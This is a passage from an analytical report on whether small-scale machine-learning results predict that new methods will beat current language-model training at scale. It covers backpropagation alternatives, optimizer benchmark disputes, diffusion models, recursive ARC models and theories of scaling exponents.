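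The tests may also have been unfair to some of the modifications that failed. Two of them had earlier shown gains in much larger mixture-of-experts models, and the team's version of one, HyperConnections, left out part of the original method.

### Learning rules other than backpropagation

A new learning rule would be a more basic change than any of these modifications, and it is what many advocates of brain-like AI have in mind. Almost all neural networks today learn by backpropagation, which passes the error at the output back through the layers to work out how each parameter contributed to it. The backward pass uses the same connection strengths as the forward pass. Real neurons have no known way to do this, so researchers have looked for rules that a brain could follow.

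In 2018 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, tested two families of such rules. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random connections. It works better than one might expect because the forward connections gradually align with the random ones. Target propagation uses a second set of learned connections, which approximately invert the layers above, to compute a target for each layer's activity.

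In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested alternatives to backpropagation under conditions that somewhat favored the alternatives. They searched for network designs that suited one form of target propagation, then tuned every learning rule separately on those designs. Many of the alternatives did well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but they did significantly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on the much larger ImageNet. None of the alternatives could train a large network on ImageNet effectively.

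That verdict has not held up completely. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) appeared later the same year, and the best published results have since improved a great deal. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists a variant of feedback alignment that reached 69.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet in 2024, against 69.7 percent for backpropagation on the same modest network. It lists no demonstration of that variant on a larger standard image network or on anything like a GPT model. Another brain-inspired rule can train transformers, but its reported image results cover only CIFAR and a small part of ImageNet. Brain-like rules have therefore passed the test they failed in 2018, but the scale they would need to reach to overtake the current paradigm has grown much larger since then.

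One such rule, direct feedback alignment, has had a proper scaling test on language. It sends the final error straight to every layer through a random matrix, so the layers can all update at once and the network needs no full backward pass. That saves about a third of the training compute. Earlier papers had described the rule as competitive based on a few chosen results. In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 57 million to 509 million parameters using both direct feedback alignment and backpropagation, and plotted the full scaling curves.

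Backpropagation won at every compute budget, and its lead widened as compute grew. Ten times more compute cut the loss by about 15 percent with backpropagation (an exponent of 0.071) and 9 percent with direct feedback alignment (0.040). The team did not subtract a loss floor. Backpropagation still won when the team assumed that special hardware would remove two-thirds of the computation. The team tuned both methods and modified the new rule in four ways to help it, so careless testing is unlikely to explain the result. However, the study covers only one alternative rule and cannot rule out a brain-like algorithm that works on quite different principles. It used no more than 32 GPUs at a time, a modest amount of hardware for such a clear result.

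### The optimizer dispute

Optimizers may provide the clearest case of a re-test itself going wrong, although a new optimizer is not a new paradigm. Three teams tested many of the same optimizers at similar scales and came to different conclusions, so comparing their work can show how much the result depends on the test.

AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately, has been the standard optimizer for nearly a decade. Newer ones such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat each matrix of parameters as a whole. Their inventors and others reported that new optimizers could reach a given loss 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW.

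*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) traced much of newer optimizers' claimed advantage over AdamW to weak baselines. Many earlier papers had trained their AdamW baseline with settings taken from GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a better-tuned baseline could eliminate a claimed twofold gain.

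The team then compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each optimizer one setting at a time until no change helped. The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on up to eight times the Chinchilla amount of about 20 tokens per parameter. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For the matrix-based optimizers, the advantage shrank from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. Curves fitted to the results suggested that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. On this evidence, the gain came partly from an error and partly from testing on small models.

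*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), which trained about 2,900 models, found a different ranking. At 720 million parameters, the clear winners were AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW that do not treat matrices as a whole. The ranking changed with run length and batch size. On a small model, six alternatives beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW rose to second place in longer ones. MARS did poorly when each update used a small batch of text and very well when it used a large one. At 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW until training went well past the Chinchilla amount, when AdamW overtook it.

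Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the disagreement on small models. The other team's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most about 0.1 million tokens, while their own used at least 0.4 million. On larger models the batch sizes were closer, but the learning rates still differed by a factor of two or more. Both teams tuned their experiments carefully by the usual standards of the field, so careful tuning evidently does not settle which method is better.

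In December 2025 a third team, Qiu, Chen and colleagues, offered an explanation for the shrinking gain in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They argued that the best settings change as a network gets wider, and change differently for each optimizer. A team that tunes a small model and scales up its settings by the wrong rule will put larger models at a growing disadvantage. Qiu and colleagues derived learning-rate rules for each optimizer from the mathematics of very wide networks. They combined these with a rule, which others had found by experiment, that weight decay (a steady pull on the parameters towards zero) should be inversely proportional to width.

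With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage disappeared quickly. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times, close to the figure Wen and colleagues had reported.

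Wen and colleagues may not have made the same mistake. They fitted separate formulas for each optimizer's settings, but the full check they describe at 1.2 billion parameters covered only AdamW. The two studies also differ in batch size and training length. Still, Qiu and colleagues produced both the steady gain and the vanishing one in a single set of experiments by changing only the scaling rule, so a faulty test could plausibly explain at least part of the shrinkage.

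The disagreement over whether the gain survives is about a tiny difference in loss. Qiu and colleagues note that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss is worth about 40 percent of the compute. With the same exponent, a method that is 1.4 times as efficient lowers the loss by about 1.7 percent at equal compute, and one that is 1.1 times as efficient lowers it by about 0.5 percent, a difference of about 1.2 percent of the loss.

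None of the three studies supports a general twofold gain over a well-tuned AdamW. It is still unknown whether a 1.4-fold gain would last beyond 1.4 billion parameters. The largest model in Qiu and colleagues' comparison took roughly 2×10^20 FLOP to train, hundreds of thousands of times less than a frontier model. Kimi K2's developers used a version of Muon to train the model, which has about a trillion parameters, so Muon can work at that scale. But that doesn't show how much compute it saved.

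### Why small tests mislead in both directions

Small models take little compute to train but are harder to tune than larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Small-Scale Experiments* by training models with many randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings has about a 28 percent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73 percent chance with the larger one.

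Trying too few settings at each model size can hide a scaling law. One study fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 settings per scale, no law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to fit one reliably, and with 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly. The predictions were accurate only with 256 settings per scale. Much of the unreliability that researchers had blamed on small models came from too little searching.

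A challenger's developers usually know its settings well and spend less effort tuning the baseline, which makes the challenger look better by comparison than it is. An outside team can make the opposite error if it re-tests the challenger with settings chosen for the incumbent. Fedus et al. and Zhao et al. both accepted the risk of underrating challengers when they fixed the settings for all methods.

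Poor tuning also distorts the slope of the scaling curve. If researchers tune too little at every scale, the smallest models suffer most, so the method looks poor at small scale and seems to catch up as it grows, as a method with a steeper scaling curve would. If they instead tune the small models well but scale up the settings by the wrong rule, the harm grows with model size and a good method's curve appears to flatten. Qiu and colleagues found this second pattern in their experiments.

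The two studies are in some tension, since Lourie and colleagues conclude that settings tuned on small models carry over to large ones with little adjustment. The conclusions may differ partly because the studies can tolerate different amounts of error. For a model with a loss of about 1 bit per character, Lourie and colleagues' margin of 0.1 bits is a tenth of the loss, while an error of 1 or 2 percent is enough to erase an optimizer's advantage. Settings can therefore keep a large model within the 0.1-bit margin and still make the wrong optimizer look better.

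Good tuning also cannot make a scaling curve reliable far beyond the data it was fitted to. When Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs per scale, the curves agreed near the tested sizes but diverged farther out, mainly because each sample implied a different loss floor. As a practical example, they used the question of where to place a transformer's normalization layers. The field took nearly three years to settle on placing them before each main operation ("pre-norm") instead of after it ("post-norm").

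The team compared pre-norm and post-norm in models of 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, with as many as 512 settings per size. The experiment used about as much compute as four or five training runs at 1 billion parameters. Pre-norm was easier to tune and performed better across the sizes tested. But when each design was fitted with its own loss floor, the extrapolated curves showed post-norm eventually overtaking. When both shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Anyone who relied on the separate fits would have seen a false sign of overtaking, even though the experiment was well run. The researchers knew the accepted answer when they began, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

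A model with a lower loss may not be more capable. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their architecture. Zhao and colleagues found exceptions among models with modified attention. One design, sigmoid attention, had a loss just 2.4 percent above the baseline but scored 16 points lower on the 12 tasks. By comparison, increasing the baseline from 1.2 billion to 3 billion parameters raised its score by 1.6 points. Comparing models by loss alone is therefore riskier when the challenger handles information in a new way, as the challengers considered here do.

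### Synthetic tasks as a cheaper check

Researchers can use synthetic tasks to look for such weaknesses before training a full language model. They generate artificial sequences that require one skill and train a tiny model on them. In a typical recall task, the model reads a list of paired symbols, then sees one of the symbols again and must give its partner. A run can take minutes, and researchers can often trace a failure to the part of the design that caused it.

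Architectures can also pass these tasks and still fall short on real text. By 2023 several architectures built on convolutions had solved the existing recall tasks perfectly. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models on real text and found that such architectures still performed worse than attention. Poor recall of earlier text accounted for 82 percent of the gap, and an attention model with 70 million parameters was better at this recall than a convolutional one with 1.4 billion. The old tasks were too easy because they involved recalling one item at a time, while real text often requires recalling several. The team therefore designed a harder version with multiple queries.

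Small tasks appear to predict performance at larger scale better when they are well chosen. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Poli, Thomas and colleagues chose among new designs using small tasks, including recall and compression. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that scores on the tasks correlated with the models' performance on text at matched compute.

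A recall task might also have exposed the weakness of sigmoid attention. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the successful modification Softpick works because it still lets a model focus on a single earlier word, which some of the failed designs do less well. But researchers choose synthetic tasks to cover skills they already know are important, mostly from studying transformers. These tasks can therefore show that a challenger has a known weakness, but passing them doesn't rule out others.

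### What the survival rates add up to

The counts from the re-tests are below. Those for Fedus and colleagues and for Tay and colleagues come from comparing their published losses.

| Re-test | Methods tried | Scale | How many kept an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartunov and colleagues, 2018 | Variants of two families of brain-like learning rules | Digits to ImageNet | None on ImageNet |
| Fedus and colleagues, 2021 | 51 transformer variants | 223 million parameters | 15, of which 7 had no extra parameters |
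| Tay and colleagues, 2022 | 10 alternatives with fitted slopes | 15 million to 40 billion parameters | None had a steeper slope; 1 of 5 early leaders still led at the largest size |
| Filipovich and colleagues, 2022 | 1 learning rule | 57 million to 509 million parameters | None |
| Semenov and colleagues, 2025 | 11 optimizers, including AdamW | 124 million to 720 million parameters | 2 clearly ahead at the largest size |
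| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | 3 optimizers against AdamW | 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | All 3, at about 1.4 times |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | 19 transformer modifications | 1.2 billion, then 3 billion parameters | 2 passed the strict test; 1 of those also trained at 3 billion |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | 10 optimizers against AdamW | 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters | 3 still ahead at the largest size, at about 1.1 times |

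No study gives an overall survival rate, and averaging these rows would not produce one because they count different things, from a slightly lower loss at one size to a steeper slope over three orders of magnitude. The choice of threshold alone can change the answer severalfold. Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements in the 2021 study, while a simple comparison of losses gives 15. Their own result could count as six successes out of 19, or only two or one, depending on the threshold.

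The true survival rate for small-scale gains is probably lower than the table suggests, because of publication bias and because the table omits the many gains that nobody followed up. Researchers who try ten ideas tend to publish the one that worked, sometimes by luck. Re-testers then usually choose the more prominent published ideas. Zhao and colleagues included only methods that somebody had already evaluated at 500 million parameters or more, and Tay and colleagues chose some of theirs because they had done well in the 2021 study. Companies also have more reason to announce a method that worked in a large run than one they tried and dropped.

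Other biases can make small-scale gains seem less likely to survive than they are. Fixed settings put unfamiliar methods at a disadvantage, and laboratories may keep their best discoveries secret. But secret successes would not help an outsider judge a published gain, and passing a strict re-test is still informative.

An example with invented numbers shows how an observer might use such evidence. Suppose that 1 challenger in 200 would keep its advantage at the largest scale, and that 80 percent of those challengers win at small scale, compared with 20 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 challengers, 50 would keep their advantage, and 40 of those would win at small scale. Another 1,990 small-scale wins would come from the other 9,950 challengers. Only 40 of the 2,030 winners would keep their advantage, so a small-scale win raises a challenger's chance of doing so from 0.5 percent to about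 2 percent.

Suppose an independent team then tunes both methods well and repeats the comparison at several scales. If this replication succeeds for 80 percent of the real winners and 2 percent of the false ones, 32 real winners and about 40 false ones remain. The chance that a remaining method is a real winner rises to about 45 percent. Most of the improvement comes from the low false-alarm rate, since the replication is no better than the original experiment at detecting real winners.

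The answer also depends heavily on how rare true challengers are, which nobody knows.

| Challengers that truly scale | Chance after a small-scale win | Chance after a good replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 77% |
| 1 in 200 | 2% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 14% |

The 2 percent false-alarm rate is hard to achieve because it must hold among challengers that one team has already wrongly found promising. If the second team reuses the first team's weak baseline, it will often repeat the same mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a successful replication of the 1-in-200 challenger would raise the chance to only 14 percent.

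A failed replication is also weaker evidence against a challenger if the test may be at fault. If replications detect 80 percent of real winners, a failure lowers the chance that the challenger is one to about 0.4 percent, slightly below where it began. If unsuitable settings cause replications to miss half of the real winners, the chance after a failure is still about 1 percent, twice the starting figure, so a challenger that has failed one replication may still deserve more attention than one that has never won anything.

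## Results that show learning from less data

Most of the gains discussed so far saved compute, but a new paradigm might instead stand out by learning much more than the current one from the same data. This sample efficiency matters commercially because developers are running short of fresh text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining, the main stage of learning from text, grows fourfold. Sample efficiency also attracts attention because children learn language from far fewer words than models do, which some researchers take as proof that a better learning algorithm exists.

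### Children and language models

Children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates the difference at four or five orders of magnitude.

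The ratio overstates the difference in learning ability, because Qwen3's text covers 119 languages and far more law, medicine and programming than any child knows. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and measure how well it learns the language. The BabyLM contest does this with limits of 10 million and 100 million words. On the contest's own tests, the winning entries in 2023 beat models trained on trillions of words. The winners were transformers that learned by filling in hidden words, so closing at least some of the gap doesn't require a new paradigm.

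Vision cannot explain most of the gap between children and language models, though the usual reply to the comparison is that children do not learn from words alone. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has received about 10^14 bytes through the optic nerves, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But children born blind also learn to speak. Current methods also struggle to use images to improve language skills. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, no entry in the track that combined images and text beat the organisers' baselines.

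Another version of the reply is that evolution did much of the training in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than 800 megabytes, and only some of them concern the brain. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, so evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained model's store of knowledge. It could have passed on a very good way of learning, but that is what a new paradigm would need, so this reply does little to weaken the case that a better algorithm exists.

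Children may also use more computation per word. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain. At that rate, a child's first 13 years come to about 4×10^23 FLOP. OpenAI used a similar amount to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, but GPT-3 was still trained on over 2,000 times as much language as a child gets. The comparison is loose because much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with language. Still, it suggests that some of a child's advantage may come from using more computation per word, which language models can also do.

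### Buying data efficiency with compute

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. The obvious ways to use more compute are to repeat the text and enlarge the model, but past a certain point both made the loss worse because the models began to memorise the text. The lowest loss the standard recipe could reach was about 3.75.

They then raised the weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value, which held back memorisation, so that larger models kept improving. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Curves fitted to the results implied that combining both changes would approach a loss of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss.

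That figure is the limit for infinitely many models of infinite size, which no real system reaches. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. A single model of that size reduced it by a factor of 2.09.

As with compute, a modest improvement in loss is worth a large saving in data. If two recipes share a loss floor and a data exponent α, and their reducible losses at the same data size are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the data saving is

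$$\frac{D'}{D} = \left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where *D* is the data the better recipe uses and *D*′ is what the other needs to match it. With a floor of 1.9, the reducible loss falls from 1.85 to 1.27, a cut of 31 percent. The fitted exponents were 0.23 to 0.24, and at 0.235 the formula turns that cut into a saving of about five times.

The exponents were nearly the same for all the recipes, so Kim and colleagues expect the saving to stay constant as data grows. They tested up to 1.6 billion tokens. A constant fivefold saving would be valuable to a developer, but it is far smaller than the gap between the amounts of data that models and children need.

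The recipe also takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the team's settings imply, the ensemble took about 1.3×10^20 FLOP to train. With plenty of text, a developer following the Chinchilla rule would use the same compute to train one model of about a billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, a hundred times as much text. So the recipe makes sense only for a developer with spare compute and no new text to train on. Running the result need not take much compute, however. The team trained a single model of 300 million parameters on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, and the single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

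Kim and colleagues took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and continued its training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but some of the gain probably comes from better tuning. With 4 billion tokens, reducing the batch size alone raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, while the full-data model used an earlier team's training settings without similar retuning.

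Contest results show the same link between compute and data efficiency. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), Hu, Mueller and colleagues report a strong relationship between the compute entrants used and their average scores. The winner combined two existing objectives, predicting the next word and filling in hidden ones. The NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest run by Q Labs, fixes the data at 100 million tokens and leaves compute unlimited. In March 2026 Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on ten times as much text. New laboratories such as Flapping Airplanes also aim at data efficiency, but their funding is evidence only of what investors expect.

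### Diffusion models and scarce text

Diffusion language models looked like a stronger challenge. They usually use the same transformer architecture as ordinary language models, but they learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. They can also write a passage by filling in blanks in any order. In 2025, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, and *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, by Ni and colleagues, compared the two kinds of model on limited text. In both papers, the ordinary models led at first, and the diffusion models overtook them after enough passes over the same text.

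The reversal plausibly happened because diffusion training hides different words on each pass, so the model gets a new exercise from the same text, while an ordinary model repeats the same exercise and starts to memorise it.

The comparisons gave both kinds of model the standard weight decay of 0.1. That sounds fair, but Kim and colleagues had shown that it is far too little for an ordinary model that reads the same text many times. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and both settings. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

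| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's clear lead disappeared once both models had strong weight decay. The losses were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the small deficit in the bottom row doesn't mean that diffusion is worse. Xu and colleagues also tuned the ordinary model more thoroughly. They used its weight decay for the diffusion model and otherwise kept the default settings, so better tuning might restore a small lead for diffusion. Ni and colleagues had also seen the reversal with 10 billion tokens of code, a hundred times the data in this test, so diffusion may still have an advantage at larger scales.

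Hiding words still helped ordinary models. Xu and colleagues trained them on both the original text and a copy with some words hidden, predicting the next word in each. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 in models already trained with strong weight decay. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. The method needs extra compute during training but doesn't change the network or how it generates text, so it is a small example of the current paradigm absorbing an outside idea.

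### Small recursive models and the ARC puzzles

The most publicised claims of learning from little data in 2025 were based on results on puzzles. In the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, usually with two attempts. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

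In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM. It had 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 tasks, and scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Its design, loosely inspired by the brain, paired a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. In October, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced both modules with a single network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of large language models such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

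In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis of how HRM's components affect its results. It first confirmed that the model was unusually good for its size, scoring 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, though only 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The team then changed one component at a time. Replacing the two-module design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points, even though nobody had tuned the replacement.

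HRM's repeated revision of its own draft answer mattered more, though it was much less advertised. Going from no revision to one raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight rounds instead of one doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with many rounds did over 15 points better even when it had only one round at test time.

ARC Prize also found that the small amount of training data was less impressive than it looked. HRM's 1,000 or so training tasks included the example pairs from the tasks used to evaluate it, though not the answers. When the team removed the other tasks, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. At test time the model gets the new grid and an identification number but not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't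 trained on. TRM has the same limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy fell to zero when the number was blank or wrong.

These models also train on each of their few examples many times. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, calculate that TRM's recipe makes about 1,000 versions of each of the 1,302 example pairs in the standard training tasks by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. The model then trains on each version about 100 times, for a total of 130 million presentations. When the researchers kept the test puzzles out of the initial training and then trained a separate copy of TRM on each puzzle's examples, its best score was 37.5 percent, compared with 19.6 percent without any initial training. More training on the test puzzle's examples raised the score in every comparison,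 so ARC scores are a poor way to compare two designs unless the training budgets match.

Recursion does help, and the benefit is clearer on other puzzles. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained several recursive models alongside a non-recursive network. Their best recursive model solved 98 percent of hard Sudokus and 85 percent of mazes, while the non-recursive network solved 18 and 8 percent. The difference was smaller on ARC-AGI-1, where the scores were 59.5 and 33.5 percent. They also found no consistent advantage in keeping HRM's two modules separate.

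In late 2026 these models are better than they were, but still weak on the harder ARC test.

| Recursive model | Date | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, on hidden tasks | August 2025 | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | October 2025 | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | September 2026 | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| STRM, a simplified TRM | November 2026 | about 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |

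The last row comes from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), which also cites a score of 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for a somewhat larger recursive model. Other approaches have improved much faster. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in the 2026 contest and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent on the public leaderboard. The contest uses different puzzles from those in the table, but the recursive models have clearly fallen behind.

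BDH-CQ, a recent system from the company Pathway with 150 million parameters, does not train on the test puzzles. It works out each rule from the examples it is shown, without changing its parameters. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report in *BDH-CQ* that it scores 29.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per task. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* relayed the researchers' view that the system signals a "post-transformer" era. The result shows low running cost, but it is little evidence of learning from less data, because Pathway trained the model on five public collections of ARC-style puzzles plus private ones and keeps much of the recipe secret.

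### Telling a new paradigm from a costlier recipe

Better sample efficiency is a much stronger sign that a new paradigm could overtake the current one if it holds at equal compute, against a tuned baseline, at several data sizes, and on tasks other than the one the method was built for. None of the results above meets all four conditions. Observers may not have to wait long for such checks. ARC Prize published its analysis of HRM about two months after the model appeared, and the stronger test of diffusion models came within a year of the first claims.

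A comparison at equal compute has to count repeated passes, every member of an ensemble, and any extra work at test time. Otherwise a method can look better only because it runs longer. FPRM's developers reported that their recursive model solved 94.2 percent of hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles. Glass and colleagues note that FPRM used up to about 100 times their own test-time budget. With their budget and the same 1,000 puzzles, it peaked at 71.1 percent.

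The same paper shows that a neglected baseline can make a new method look much better than it is. TRM's published score on hard mazes was 85.3 percent, about nine points below the 94.2 percent that Glass and colleagues' own model scored. They found that TRM's training code rotated and reflected the mazes in a way that made some of the answers inconsistent with the test. After they corrected this and retuned the training, TRM reached 94.5 percent, about the same as their model.

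Testing at several data sizes can show whether a challenger's data saving grows with scale, as it would with a steeper curve. Suppose a challenger trained on 200 million tokens matches an incumbent trained on five times as many. If both have a data exponent of 0.24, the incumbent would still need five times as much data to match the challenger at 20 trillion tokens. If the challenger's exponent is 0.30, the incumbent would need about 90 times as much.

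Rankings can also change with the amount of data. Another recursive model, SFPRM, solved 96.6 percent of hard Sudokus after training on 5,000 puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles, it peaked at 73.6 percent and then fell to 14.7 percent as training continued, while TRM peaked at 88.3 percent. Comparisons also need to vary model size, because Xu and colleagues found that scarce text hurts large models more than small ones. The standard Chinchilla formula does not account for this, so a data saving estimated with it may be wrong at other model sizes.

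Testing a model on unfamiliar problems can show that it has learned a task too narrowly. Shakhvalieva and colleagues gave models a list of numbers and a result, and asked for the arithmetic operations that connect them. One version of their model got 99.6 percent right when the results were in the range it had trained on, but only 17.9 percent when they were larger. Another version, which differed only in how training passed errors back through the repeated steps, got 96.3 percent right in the training range and 71.2 percent on larger results. A test limited to the training range would have favored the first version, even though it did much worse outside that range. BDH-CQ has a similar weakness. After being given examples of two to four bars sorted by height, it was nearly perfect with five bars but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight.

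The unfamiliar tasks used to test a challenger to language models should eventually include language. General-purpose models with about 30 billion parameters solved none of the Sudokus in Shakhvalieva and colleagues' tests, but one scored 36 percent on ARC-AGI-1 without any training for the comparison. The recursive models are far better at Sudoku, but each needed training for its own kind of puzzle, and none of these experiments tested whether the advantage carries over to ordinary text.

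## Theoretical advances as a sign

Experiments can reveal a challenger only after someone has built it. Theory might provide an earlier sign by showing that a better method is possible or what it would have to look like. Researchers have tried to explain what determines the scaling exponent, prove what different architectures can compute, and work out how the brain learns. The explanations of the scaling exponent are currently the most useful for judging challengers, although they do not yet agree.

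### What sets the slope

Most of these explanations trace the exponent to the data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, start from the idea that natural data vary in far fewer independent ways than their format allows. Most arrangements of pixels, for instance, don't form a recognisable image. If the data vary in *d* independent ways, halving the distance between neighbouring training examples takes 2^*d* times as many examples. For a network that interpolates smoothly between examples, the reducible loss falls roughly as the amount of data to the power −4/*d*. If *d* is 40, the exponent is −0.1, and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times as much data. If *d* is 20, it takes 32 times as much.

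The 4/*d* rule worked well when one network generated the data for another, but less clearly on real images. Adding noise to small photographs strongly affected the exponent, but merging the categories that the network had to tell apart had no visible effect. Architecture also mattered, since widening the network raised the exponent up to a point.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the *k*-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1), a model that has learned the first *n* skills has a reducible loss proportional to *n* to the power −α. When each skill takes *c* parameters, a model with *N* parameters learns about *N*/*c* of them, so

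$$L - E \propto \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

A better architecture might need only half as many parameters per skill. This would have the same effect as doubling the parameter count at every model size, so it would improve the scaling law's constant without changing its slope.

The same reasoning applies to data. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the data exponent is α/(α + 1), and a method that needs fewer examples for every skill by the same factor again changes only the constant. The slope would change if learning each skill made the rarer ones easier to learn. If the number of examples needed for the *k*-th skill falls as *k* to the power −*s*, the data exponent becomes α/(α + 1 − *s*). With α at 0.08, close to what Michaud and colleagues measured for a family of language models, an *s* of 0.5 would raise the exponent from 0.074 to 0.138. This calculation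 extends their model and is not one of their experimental results, but it gives a fairly precise meaning to the hope that a new paradigm could "learn to learn".

The evidence that language models work this way is tentative. In an artificial task with 500 subtasks, networks learned each subtask suddenly, and the average over all of them followed a smooth power law. In real text, the loss on most words fell at several scales instead of dropping once.

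A more recent theory makes a prediction that is easier to check. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from two numbers measured in the text, β and γ. The statistical link between two words weakens as the distance between them to the power −β, and the remaining uncertainty about the next word falls as the length of the preceding text seen to the power −γ.

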